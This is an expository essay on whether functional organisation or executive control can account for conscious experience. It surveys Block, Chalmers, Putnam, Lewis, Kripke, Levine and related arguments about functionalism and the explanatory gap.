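# Whether functional or executive structure alone can account for conscious experience

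## Experience, functional organisation and executive control

The functional facts about a brain, or any other system, include what parts it has, how each part affects the rest, and how the system chooses among goals and directs its movements. Functionalists, who hold that its causal role makes a mental state the state it is, think that all these facts together determine whether the system has conscious experiences, though they disagree about the sense in which they do. Their opponents think that experience could be absent or different even if every causal role were still filled.

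Some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "consciousness" for several things. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) listed some of these, including telling stimuli apart, reporting one's mental states, paying attention, controlling behaviour deliberately, and being awake. He called the problems of explaining them "easy" because the ordinary methods of cognitive science suit them. The "hard problem" is to explain experience itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, experience resists the kind of functional explanation that has worked elsewhere in psychology.

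### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Tasting coffee feels like something to the person who tastes it, and so does having a toothache. A sound from the left feels different from the same sound from the right. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. In the phrase that Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature or to be in a conscious state. The properties that characterise a state by what it is like to have it are called qualia, a term that leaves their nature open. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Ned Block (1995) concedes that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is point to it with synonyms and examples. He does not find this embarrassing, because attempts at reductive definition have generally gone badly in philosophy.

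Block contrasts phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, which he can define. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Someone who sees a pan boiling over can infer that the stove is on, reach for the knob, and tell whoever is in the next room. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants chimpanzees to count as access-conscious. The word "rational" excludes the forced guesses of people with blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but guess well about what is there.

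Access consciousness is functional by definition, since a content is access-conscious because of what its representation does in the system that has it. Phenomenal consciousness is not defined this way, and whether it can still be reduced to function is disputed. Block assumes that it cannot, but allows in a footnote that its scientific nature may have something to do with information processing.

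In one of Block's examples, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's description, the person experienced the sound of the drill all along but could use it in reasoning and deliberate action only from noon, so before then they had experience without access. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, replied that the information was available the whole time but went unused. He proposed to define access as direct availability for global control, meaning control over a wide range of behaviour. On that definition, the drill is accessible before noon as well as experienced. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, a later revision of his paper, Block changed his own definition to require that a representation actually be broadcast to the systems that reason and act, because experience is something going on at a time,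 whereas availability is only a disposition. He also thought that Chalmers's wording would count a slug as access-conscious merely because it has some machinery for controlling its few resources.

Whether the drill example separates experience from access depends a good deal on how strictly one defines access. It also depends on trusting the impression, formed at noon, of having heard the drill earlier. Block grants that he is relying on introspection here.

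In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues argue that potentially phenomenal content and access are two conditions that every conscious state must meet, rather than two kinds of consciousness. A background noise that no other system in the brain has accessed would then count as unconscious processing, however rich its content. They still grant that access does not logically entail experience, and they leave open whether functionalism is true, so their account does not settle whether function alone can explain experience.

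### Where executive control comes in

Psychologists use "executive functions" for the top-down processes people need when habit and instinct are not enough. According to the meta-analysis *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (2025), the most studied are updating working memory, inhibition, and shifting. A driver who has to leave the daily commute by an unfamiliar exit must keep the new route in mind and suppress the usual turn. Executive control covers the functions that select goals, hold information for use, inhibit responses, switch tasks and direct action. An agent is a system that pursues goals by selecting and controlling its own actions. Neither definition mentions experience, because including it would settle by definition whether executive structure can account for it.

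Many theories treat consciousness as a kind of executive processing without specifying the mechanisms. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* (2021) identifies a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter as one that does specify them. In *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (1990), Schacter used the model to explain why brain-damaged patients often show knowledge they are not aware of having. For instance, amnesic patients learned to program a microcomputer over months of practice, but some could not remember at the start of a session that they had ever worked on one.

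In Block's version of the model, specialised modules each handle one sort of information, such as faces, words or positions in space. They send their results to a box that Schacter called the Conscious Awareness System and that Block relabels "phenomenal consciousness". This box combines the results and passes them to an Executive System, which directs reasoning, report and deliberate action. A separate system for habits and skills does not feed into the phenomenal consciousness box, which helps the model account for skills that amnesic patients acquire without recalling the practice. The modules also connect directly to the response systems. Some people who cannot recognise faces do well when they have to guess which of two politicians' names goes with a face. According to the model, damage has cut the link from the face module to the phenomenal consciousness box, but the module still influences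 the guess through its direct connection to the response systems.

In this model, executive control comes after experience. A content reaches the Executive System through the phenomenal box, and getting there is roughly what makes it access-conscious. Block uses the model only as an illustration and declines to endorse it. He is not committed to a single executive system or to a module for experience, and he leaves open that experience might be a feature of the whole brain. Schacter warned that drawing the box does not solve the problem of awareness, and called the box shorthand for the idea that awareness takes more than activity in a module.

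The middle box integrates results and forwards them, but another device might do the same, so what the box adds is unclear. Block imagines an ersatz module that has the same effects on the rest of the system but contains no experience, and he thinks people know too little about experience to judge whether such a module could exist. Even if it could, experience might still do something in humans. In Block's analogy, an electrical computer might run the same computations as a hydraulic one without using water, but that would not show that the water in the hydraulic computer did nothing. Experience could likewise be how human brains get information to the Executive System, even if other systems do it another way.

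The analogy also answers an objection from the neuropsychologist Martha Farah. She had argued that perception without awareness is always worse than normal perception, whereas bypassing a consciousness module should leave performance intact. Her objection holds only if the module does no information processing. If it does process information, bypassing it should impair performance, just as draining a hydraulic computer would.

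Block also draws two rival diagrams. In one, the phenomenal box and the Executive System are a single system. In the other, the Executive System comes first and experience is a by-product that controls nothing. He argues against the single system by citing solutions that pop into a person's head. The reasoning behind them was presumably high-level executive work, yet the person didn't experience it. He acknowledges that this counts only against a version in which all executive processing is conscious. Chalmers finds the by-product diagram very strange, because if the experience module has no effect on anything else, a surgeon could remove it without changing what the patient does or even reports, and no evidence could support its existence. He thinks a module for experience makes sense only if it also makes contents available for control, and he doubts that the brain has any single module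 of that kind.

### Functional organisation

Whether a substitute module would leave a mind's organisation unchanged depends on what counts as its organisation. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defines functional organisation as the abstract pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. A full specification includes the number of parts, the possible states of each part, the rules by which each part's next state depends on the input and the present states of all the parts, and a further rule that determines the output. It does not include what the parts are made of.

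Take a system with three parts, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0), and let time move in steps. Four rules define it:

- A is on at the next step exactly when the input is on now.
- B is on at the next step exactly when A is on now.
- C is on at the next step exactly when A and B are both on now.
- The output is on at the next step exactly when C is on now.

If the input comes on for two steps and then goes off, the system runs like this:

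| Step | Input | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system is a crude detector of sustained inputs. An input that lasts only one step never turns C on, because A has gone off by the time B comes on.

An electrician could build the machine from relays, or a plumber could build it from tanks and valves. "On" would be a current in the first and a full tank in the second, and "off" would be no current or an empty tank. As long as both follow the same four rules, they have the same functional organisation, and the relays and tanks are different realisers of the same roles. A functional duplicate of a person would share the person's functional organisation in this way, but at a much finer grain. Chalmers adds that the two must be in corresponding states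 at the time. Otherwise a sleeping twin might count as a duplicate of a waking one, even though their experiences differ.

A brain has many functional organisations, depending on how finely one divides it. Its parts could be the two hemispheres or individual neurons. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and thinks the neural level is probably fine enough. The choice matters for the middle box in Schacter's model. Replacing that box with a substitute that passes on the same information leaves the organisation unchanged at the grain of the diagram, but may change it a great deal at the grain of neurons, since the substitute could work by quite different internal steps.

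Executive structure is a fairly coarse part of functional organisation. Two systems could select goals, inhibit responses and switch tasks in the same way while differing in how they process colour or tissue damage. Someone who holds that executive structure alone suffices for experience must also hold that a fine-grained functional duplicate of a conscious person is conscious, because the duplicate has the same executive structure. But one can believe that the whole fine-grained organisation suffices and still doubt that executive structure alone does.

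### What "derived from function" can mean

The claim that experience derives from function may mean that functional facts entail facts about experience a priori, so that anyone who knew the functional facts could work out the facts about experience by reasoning alone. The detector above is a simple example of such an entailment. We can work out from its rules, without building it, that a one-step input never turns C on.

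A claim of metaphysical necessity concerns what could have been, whether or not anyone can work it out. If function metaphysically necessitates experience, the function could not have been present without the experience. Many philosophers think such a connection can hold without being deducible, and their stock example is water. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, because nobody could have learned it by reflecting on the word. But given that water is H₂O, there could not have been water without H₂O.

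Natural necessity is weaker than logical necessity. It requires only that the actual laws of nature guarantee experience wherever the function occurs. Chalmers compares this to the law of gravity, which makes a dropped stone fall but could logically have been different.

Chalmers accepts the natural tie and rejects the two stronger claims. In the paper on absent qualia, he argued that any functional duplicate of a conscious system has the same experiences, even if it is made of silicon chips, water pipes or the population of a country. He called this "nonreductive functionalism" and left open whether anything stronger holds. In his reply to Block two years later, he took experience to be distinct from any physical or functional property because we can conceive of a zombie, a being that duplicates a conscious one but has no experience. The two positions are consistent because he thinks that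 the laws of nature rule out zombies but could have been different.

Experiments that find experience wherever some function occurs support a natural tie between the two, but cannot by themselves show anything stronger. An imagined case of the function without experience bears on whether experience can be deduced from the function. It bears on metaphysical necessity only with a further premise about how conceiving relates to possibility. A real case of the function without experience would refute all three claims, because whatever can be deduced, or holds in every way the world could have been, also holds in the actual world.

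If a system had the relevant functional organisation, or executive control of its reasoning and action, but no experience, that would count against the idea that function suffices for experience. Experience might also occur without an agent. Block asks readers to imagine an animal whose capacity for experience survives brain damage that has destroyed its centres of reasoning and rational control. It might be in pain and unable to do anything organised about it. Such an animal would show that experience does not require executive control, but some other functional organisation in what remains of its brain might still be enough for the pain.

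## Functionalism: defining mental states by what they do

If "pain" means a state with certain causes and effects, then anyone who knew all the causes and effects at work in an animal could work out by reasoning alone whether it was in pain. Some functionalists have tried to supply definitions that would allow this. Others think that pain is a functional state in the way that water is H₂O, and that scientists would have to discover this.

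### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam (1975) proposed in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He relied on a machine table, which gives the probabilities of a system's possible next states and motor outputs for each current state and combination of sensory inputs. The detector of sustained inputs described above has such a table if each combination of A, B and C counts as a single state, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1. The table specifies only how a state leads to other states and to outputs.

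On Putnam's hypothesis, an animal can feel pain only if a table of the right kind describes it, and it is in pain exactly when its inputs belong to a certain set. He could say only roughly what the right kind is. The animal must have something like a ranking of preferences and be able to learn from experience. It must also have sensors that normally respond to bodily damage, and rank their signals very low. Putnam also required that the animal not be divisible into parts that each have a table of this kind, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing in pain.

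According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), most functionalists have since moved away from machine tables because each state in them is a total state of the system. A person can be in pain, hungry and worried about the rent at once, and a theory of pain should be able to distinguish the pain from the hunger and the worry.

### Lewis's method of definition

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduced another method with a detective story. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. X was once Body's business partner, Y set a time bomb, X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but the audience can follow because the story lays out three roles, and "X", "Y" and "Z" name whoever filled them. If the audience then learns that the story is true of Plum,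 Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis's point is that they deduce this rather than merely adopting it for the sake of a simpler theory.

He proposed to treat "pain", "anxiety" and the other mental words like the detective's names. The story in this case is common-sense psychology, meaning all the platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, shows how the method works on a theory that he himself calls moronic. It has one input, two internal states and one output:

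1. State the theory: sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes both anxiety and saying "ouch".
2. Replace the mental words with variables: sitting on a tack causes P, and P causes both Q and saying "ouch".
3. Assert that something fits: there are states P and Q such that sitting on a tack causes P, and P causes both Q and saying "ouch". Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
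4. Define pain: a system is in pain if and only if there are states P and Q related in this way, and the system is in P.

With ∃ for "there is" and an arrow for "causes", the definition is:

x is in pain ⟺ ∃P ∃Q (tack → P, and P → Q, and P → "ouch", and x is in P)

The right-hand side mentions tacks, an utterance and causation, but contains no mental words. Now suppose an engineer builds a robot with two relays and a loudspeaker, and describes it as follows:

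- Sitting on a tack closes the robot's relay A.
- Closing relay A closes relay B and makes the loudspeaker play "ouch".
- Relay A is closed now.

The first two facts establish that having relay A closed and having relay B closed are related as P and Q are in the definition. The third establishes that the robot has relay A closed. So the robot is in pain. This reasoning is valid, and the engineer needs no further observation to reach the conclusion.

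Whether the conclusion is true depends on the definition. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a similar machine, with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a tape-recorded "ouch", and takes it as obvious that the machine feels no pain. Lewis's definition would be far harder to satisfy, because it would draw on everything people commonly know about pain, belief, desire and other mental states. He also allowed for mistakes in common sense by requiring only that most of these platitudes be true.

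A system must do more than go through a matching sequence of events to satisfy such a definition. If someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, we could pair the bucket's physical condition at each moment with a state of a machine that tracks odd and even numbers. But the bucket would not have responded to a different input as the machine does, so Block denies that it realises the machine's states. Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the definition. The robot fails this test because current through relay A presumably also warms a wire, and the warmth fits the role of "anxiety" just as well as relay B does. A serious theory would have to describe anxiety in enough detail to distinguish the two.

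### Meaning or discovery

Block uses the term "conceptual functionalism" for the view that such definitions capture our ordinary mental concepts. This is the version on which the functional facts would entail a priori who is in pain, because being in pain would just mean being in a state with a certain role.

Lewis offered only modest evidence that mental words work this way. He called the idea a working hypothesis and said he had not tested it. He knew that nobody had ever introduced the word "pain" as part of a theory, but thought it might mean what it would have meant if someone had. He pointed out that the platitudes about pain sound true by definition, and that many philosophers have found it plausible to define mental states in terms of behaviour. This gives some reason to think that causes and effects are part of what "pain" means, but less reason to think they are all of it, because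 someone could accept the platitudes and still use the word for a particular feeling.

"Psychofunctionalism", Block's name for the scientific version, takes the roles that define mental states from experimental psychology. Its supporters claim only an identity discovered by observation, not an analysis of what people mean by "pain". Putnam, who held this view, compared pain with temperature: a person can know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, but temperature is still mean molecular kinetic energy. The identity might be metaphysically necessary, as with water and H₂O, even though nobody could deduce it.

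### The role or its realiser

Functionalists also disagree about what pain is. In humans, some neural process presumably fills the role of pain, and philosophers usually call it C-fibre firing, without much concern for the physiology. Role functionalists say that pain is the property of having some state that fills the role, while realiser functionalists say that pain in humans is the C-fibre firing itself.

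Lewis took the second view. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he compared experiences with the unlocked state of a bicycle lock. A lock is unlocked when it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when pulled gently. In a certain kind of lock, the alignment of slotted discs fills that role, so in those locks the alignment is the unlocked state. Similarly, if "pain" means whatever fills the pain role, and physiologists find that C-fibre firing fills it in humans, then human pain is C-fibre firing. This identity is contingent, since something else might have filled the role.

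On the realiser view, we can still deduce that someone is in pain. Lewis distinguishes pain from the property of being in pain, which humans and Martians could share even if different states filled the role of pain in each. Block compares this to two lotteries, where the winning number may be 17 in one and 596 in the other, and the numbers have only winning in common.

Lewis's treatment of unusual cases makes the deduction harder. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, summarises two of them. A madman's pain has causes and effects quite unlike those of normal pain, and a Martian has pain because cavities in its feet inflate. Lewis wanted to allow for both. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he said that to be in pain is to be in the state that fills the pain role for one's kind. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills that role in people generally. So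 a full description of one individual's functional organisation might not reveal whether it was in pain. We would also need to know what kind of creature it was and what the state does in others of that kind.

### Reasons to accept the view

Putnam's main argument is that someone who thinks pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain has to find one such state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The same state would have to occur in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since the octopus eye and the mammalian eye evolved separately and are nearly identical. But the general theory requires a shared physical and chemical state for every psychological state, so it would fail if hunger alone had a different chemical basis in the octopus.

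This is a good argument for preferring functional states to chemical ones. It is a weaker argument that pain is a functional state, because the octopus would also be in pain if a law of nature merely made pain accompany a certain organisation.

Lewis went further and argued from causation that nothing non-physical could fill an experience's role. Experiences typically cause behaviour, and he took this to be part of what makes them experiences. He also assumed that physics can in principle explain every physical event, including every bodily movement. If so, something non-physical would have no movements left to explain. The argument is valid, but its first premise is the claim about meaning for which Lewis had only modest evidence.

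Treating experiences as inner causes has an advantage over defining them as dispositions to behave. Lewis could allow for a perfect actor who pretends to be in pain all his life, and for a paralysed person who is in pain but can never show it.

The same argument causes trouble for role functionalists. When someone stubs a toe and winces, the neural event seems to explain the wince completely, so the further property of having some state or other in the pain role seems to cause nothing. Lewis accepted that it causes nothing. He thought that citing it would be like saying that some meat cooked because it had the property of being either fried in one Melbourne suburb or boiled in another. Role functionalists can therefore say that humans and octopuses are literally in the same state, but they have to explain how that state causes wincing.

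Other functionalists appeal to simplicity. *Function and phenomenology* (1995) recommends identifying experience with certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, because this is simpler than adding experience as something extra. Putnam similarly noted that if light were only correlated with electromagnetic radiation, we would have to ask why they occur together, but the question does not arise if they are the same thing. But properties can be reliably correlated without being identical. Metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, and a law relates the two, but as Block observes, it would be silly to conclude that the two kinds of conductivity are one property. Simplicity can also justify only adopting an identity as the best theory, not deducing it.

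### Does the feeling fit the role?

A critic might accept a functional theory of pain but object that it omits how pain feels. Lewis (1983) replied in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what it is for a state to be pain is already a theory of how that state feels. This reply is correct but limited, because a critic who agrees that pain is a feeling may for that reason deny that its functional role defines it.

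Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, argues that the feeling of pain and its functional role at least suit each other. The philosopher Joseph Levine had asked why C-fibre firing should go with the feeling of pain rather than some other feeling. Farkas thinks he should have compared the feeling with the role, since other neurons might have filled that role. Pain is unpleasant, so people unsurprisingly try to avoid it. It also has a felt location, which directs attention to the injured part, and it tends to be worse when the damage is worse. The smell of gasoline would fill this role badly. Even if each body part had its own smell, someone who had hurt a knee and a hand might have to separate two mixed smells, such as onion and burnt toast.

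Farkas uses "Phenomenal Functionalism" for the view that experiences have at least some of their functional roles because of how they feel. She thinks this view fits best with treating feelings as basic, though she notes that an ordinary functionalist, who explains the feeling by the role, would expect the same fit.

Farkas's explanation starts with the feeling. If a state is unpleasant, we can see why an animal would avoid it. To derive experience from function, we would have to infer an unpleasant feeling from the avoidance. The fit between the two would justify that inference only if nothing except an unpleasant feeling could produce the avoidance, and Farkas does not argue for this. She grants that her account cannot explain why there are any feelings at all. One of the brain's two main visual pathways, for instance, arguably converts visual input into commands for movement without giving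 rise to consciousness.

A functionalist cannot close this gap by defining "unpleasant" as "tending to cause avoidance". The feeling would no longer be an extra assumption, but saying that people avoid pain because it is unpleasant would explain almost nothing. The explanation is informative only if "unpleasant" refers to a feeling, and then it assumes what we wanted to derive.

The fit is more useful to someone who already knows what the feelings are like. Farkas imagines a scientist who has had the full range of normal experiences and has studied the physiology, but doesn't know which process goes with which experience. She thinks the scientist could eventually match them. This is plausible for pain and pleasure but less so for two similar shades of red, and Farkas is unsure about such small differences.

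Pain may not be a single state with a single role. Block reports that after frontal lobotomies, patients typically say they still have pains but are no longer bothered by them. They recognise a pinprick as sharp but often have little desire to avoid it. Farkas attributes the unpleasantness of pain to a separate emotional component, so her explanation of avoidance applies to that component and not to the sharpness these patients still recognise. Block suggests that a pain may be a compound of a felt quality and a functional state.

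### Too loose or too tight

Block calls a theory of mind "liberal" if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that have them. A theory built on only a few platitudes can be liberal enough to attribute mental states to the two-relay robot. Adding platitudes would exclude the robot, but perhaps not a large population whose members reproduce a person's organisation by passing signals to one another. Adding details from human psychology or, as William Lycan suggested, from human physiology could exclude the population too.

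The extra details create the opposite problem. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our novels and films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours. The Martians might store a great deal in memory where we compute, or be born with abilities that we have to learn. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they do not really think or enjoy anything. He grants that a universal psychology, covering every creature with a mind, would avoid both problems, but says we cannot yet tell whether such a science is possible.

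Specifying inputs and outputs raises the same difficulty. If the definition refers to nerve impulses, it excludes anything without nerves, and if it refers to moving arms and legs, it excludes a snake-like creature that might well have a mind. If it refers only to "input 1" and "output 1", without saying what they are, then someone wealthy enough could in principle manipulate Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits matched a person's functional organisation. Block takes it as given that the economy would still have no mental states.

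Lewis later suggested describing behaviour by what it would have achieved in suitable surroundings. For example, a player's foot moves so that a ball in front of it on flat ground would have reached a teammate. This description could apply to an alien or a machine, but only one with some sort of foot. Block had already imagined a person so badly burned that the best way left to communicate is to think exciting or dull thoughts, which an audience reads as Morse code from the brain's electrical activity. The brain is then part of the output device. If no physical description covers every possible realiser of a mental state, as functionalists say, then presumably none covers every possible output either. Block does not consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks it is up to functionalists to show how a suitable description could be given.

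A functional definition that is too loose threatens the claim that function suffices for experience more than one that is too tight. A definition of pain that only humans satisfy is wrong about pain in general, but everything that satisfies it might still be in pain. A fine-grained functional duplicate of a person, with the same inputs and outputs, would satisfy even a very tight definition, so the tightness of a definition, known as chauvinism, is no evidence that such a duplicate would lack experience.

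## The explanatory gap between function and experience

Functionalists who compare pain with water or heat expect scientists to discover what pain is. Saul Kripke argued that the comparison fails because we can distinguish heat from the feeling of heat, but not pain from the feeling of pain.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) called a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented them. Kripke thought that "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" were rigid too. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing, they do so in every possible situation. So if heat is molecular motion, there could not have been heat without molecular motion, and if pain is C-fibre stimulation, there could not have been pain without C-fibre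 stimulation.

Both results seem wrong at first, because it seems that heat could have turned out to be something other than molecular motion. Kripke explained this impression away. People identify heat by the sensation it gives them, and something else could have given them that sensation. When they seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, they are really imagining the sensation of heat with a different cause. This explanation does not work for pain. The sensation of pain is pain, so anyone who imagines the sensation without C-fibre firing is already imagining pain without C-fibre firing.

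Kripke also put this in terms of what God would have to do. To create heat, God need only set molecules moving, and making creatures feel that motion as heat is a separate task. Making creatures feel C-fibre firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or nothing, also seems to be a separate task. But if pain were C-fibre firing, God would have nothing left to do once the C-fibres were firing. Kripke thought this counted heavily against materialism, the view that all the facts follow necessarily from the physical facts, though he allowed that materialists might find another way to explain away the impression that there is a separate task.

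The argument bears on Lewis's view that pain is whatever state fills the pain role. C-fibre firing might not have filled that role, so the state that is someone's pain could have existed without being a pain. Kripke found this absurd. Lewis has to reply that "pain" is not rigid and that it picks out whatever fills the role, much as "the inventor of bifocals" picks out whoever invented them.

### Levine's argument

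Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, kept Kripke's intuition but drew a weaker conclusion from it. He also extended the argument to role functionalists, who do not identify pain with a neural state. If F is the complete functional description of pain, whatever that turns out to be, the claim that being in pain is being in state F seems as open to doubt as the claim that it is C-fibre firing.

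Levine thought this was because both statements leave something unexplained. People first knew heat as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and produces certain sensations. Physicists showed how moving molecules do these things, which leaves nothing more to understand about heat except the sensation itself. Physiologists can similarly explain the causal role of pain by showing how a sharp object excites nerve endings, how these excite C-fibres, and how the C-fibres set off avoidance. But our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing seems to fit that feeling better than another. Levine made the same point about colour. We can imagine the brain process for seeing ripe apples going with the experience we have of cucumbers as easily as with the one we have of apples.

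In a later paper, *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, he compared this with an explanation that does work, of why water boils:

1. H₂O molecules move at various speeds, and some of the fast ones near the surface escape the forces that hold the liquid together.
2. The pressure that these escaping molecules exert depends on how strong the forces are, and rises as the molecules speed up.
3. When this pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere, large bubbles form in the liquid and burst at the surface.

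Levine thinks that once we fill in enough detail and hold the rest of chemistry fixed, we cannot conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level, though we can imagine some other substance behaving like water. With pain and C-fibre firing, we can imagine either without the other. However much neurophysiology or information processing we add to the explanation, it still seems coherent to suppose that all of it could happen without feeling like anything.

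Levine holds that the explanation of boiling works because our concept of water is a concept of something with a certain causal role. We first work out the role, and then chemists find the mechanism that fills it. He admits that he has no theory of concepts to support this. If all our beliefs about water helped to fix the concept, learning chemistry would change it, and we would no longer be learning about the same thing. If only some of them do, he knows of no good way to say which.

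A materialist might answer that some facts have no explanation. Levine accepted this about the value of the gravitational constant, which he had been told does not follow from any more basic law. But he expects unexplained facts to come at the most basic level of physics. Experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems, and he finds it odd that a basic fact should first appear there. This is a fair objection to materialists, who expect physics to explain whatever happens in complex systems, but it has less force against someone who already believes in separate laws for experience.

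The gap also makes it hard to know who is in pain. Suppose we meet aliens who behave as we do and share our functional organisation but have hydraulic nervous systems. Human pain might be C-fibre firing, which the aliens lack, or it might be the broader state of having either firing C-fibres or opening valves, which they share. Levine cannot see what evidence would decide between these. Functionalists face the same difficulty, because they must say how closely a creature's organisation must resemble ours before it shares our pain. If we knew which features of the organisation explained the feeling, we could look for those features in the aliens.

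Levine did not conclude that experience is non-physical. What we can imagine depends on our ideas, and he thought even very clear ideas might not match what is possible. Pain could therefore be a physical or functional state even though nobody can see why it should be. He also thought there was a good argument for materialism, because it is hard to understand how non-physical feelings could affect what people do. The gap he described is a reason to doubt that experience can be deduced from function, but it leaves open whether function necessitates experience. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Frank Jackson and Chalmers among the writers who infer some form of dualism from the gap.

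### Chalmers's explanatory argument

Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, turned the gap into an argument with two premises:

1. A physical account of something can explain its structure and its function, but nothing else.
2. An explanation of structure and function is not enough to explain experience.
3. So experience has no physical explanation.

"Structure" here means arrangement in space and time, and "function" means causal role in producing behaviour. To conclude that experience is not physical, Chalmers needs the further premise that whatever has no physical explanation is not physical. Levine would reject that premise.

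The second premise alone is a problem for functionalists, because a functional account explains only function. Chalmers needs the first premise to rule out an explanation based on the physics of whatever fills the functional roles.

### What counts as structure

Physicists characterise mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new rules, but Chalmers thinks they still describe only structure and how it changes over time. He argues that we can deduce only further truths about structure and change from such descriptions. Truths about experience are not of this kind, so in his view even a completed physics would not entail them.

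The philosopher Daniel Stoljar thinks experience may depend on physical properties that only an ideal physics would describe. He argues in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* that Chalmers's case against this view is unpersuasive whatever "structure" is taken to mean.

If structural truths are truths about relations, we can deduce non-relational truths from them, because the distances between points fix the shape of the region they make up. Some truths about experience are also relational, such as the truth that one pain is more intense than another. Derk Pereboom proposed a broader meaning of "structural" that also covers a thing's own properties if they result entirely from relations among its parts, as the shape of a brain might. Chalmers's argument then requires that the feeling of touching velvet is not structural in this broader sense. Stoljar thinks this is an open question that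 nobody can settle by introspection. A functionalist can use this point too, since functional organisation consists largely of relations among parts.

Chalmers calls a truth structural if we can state it using only the vocabulary of space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. Stoljar objects that Chalmers elsewhere explains spatial words in terms of experience, so that "space" means roughly whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. A truth about space would then seem to entail that experiences exist. If Chalmers dropped the spatial vocabulary to avoid this, he could say only that certain objects have certain properties related by certain laws. Someone who knew every truth of that sort about the early Earth would still not know that a volcano had erupted.

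Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, replies that the entailment depends on a trick, because something can be the normal cause of an experience without ever causing it. Suppose that certain mushrooms are the normal cause of some distinctive human experience. They could have grown in a world where humans never evolved. To deduce that a world contains experiences, we also need the premise that things there have the effects they normally have here.

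Roelofs shows that a premise comparing worlds can bring in non-structural facts even when it seems to be only about structure. Suppose that a certain shape, the T-shape, belongs most often to happy tortoises in our world. We then learn that in another world the T-shape belongs to whatever most often has it in ours. It follows that the other world contains happy tortoises, although we seem to have learned only about shapes. Nobody would conclude that facts about happiness follow from facts about shape. Roelofs therefore restricts Chalmers's claim to what follows from structural truths about a single world.

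In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers prefers to distinguish two concepts of space. The everyday concept may refer partly to our experiences, but physicists define space by its role in physical laws. Materialism is a claim about the properties that physicists describe. He adds that he needs only one truth about experience that physics does not entail. Even if the everyday meaning of "space" guaranteed that some humans have experiences, it would not guarantee that a particular dog does.

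These replies answer the charge that Chalmers contradicts himself. They do not show that physics must always be purely structural, or that the feeling of velvet could not result from relations among parts. But a richer physics would be little help to someone who wants to derive experience from function alone. A functional specification, such as the four rules for the detector of sustained inputs, lists only parts, states and dependencies. If an ideal physics explained experience by adding further properties, the functional specification would still not explain it.

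### Is there anything left to explain?

Chalmers's second premise depends on the hard problem being separate from the easy ones. Chalmers thinks that even after scientists have found every mechanism by which people discriminate stimuli or report their mental states, we can still ask why experience accompanies these mechanisms.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared this question with a mistake a vitalist might have made about life. Vitalists thought living things could not be purely mechanical. Dennett imagined one who accepts a full account of growth, metabolism and reproduction but still insists that life itself remains unexplained. We would now say there was nothing left to explain, and perhaps our descendants will say the same about experience.

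Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replied that the vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could grow, adapt and reproduce, so the facts that puzzled them were themselves functions. Biologists answered them by finding the mechanisms that perform those functions. According to Chalmers, the vitalist philosopher C. D. Broad thought that being alive just meant behaving in certain ways, but denied that this was true of being conscious.

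Patricia and Paul Churchland offered similar comparisons with heat and light. Paul Churchland imagined someone objecting that electromagnetic theory leaves out the "luminescence" of light. Chalmers observes that the objection is tempting only if "luminescence" means the experience of seeing light. Physicists reasonably left that experience out because it was not their subject, but a theory of experience has to explain it.

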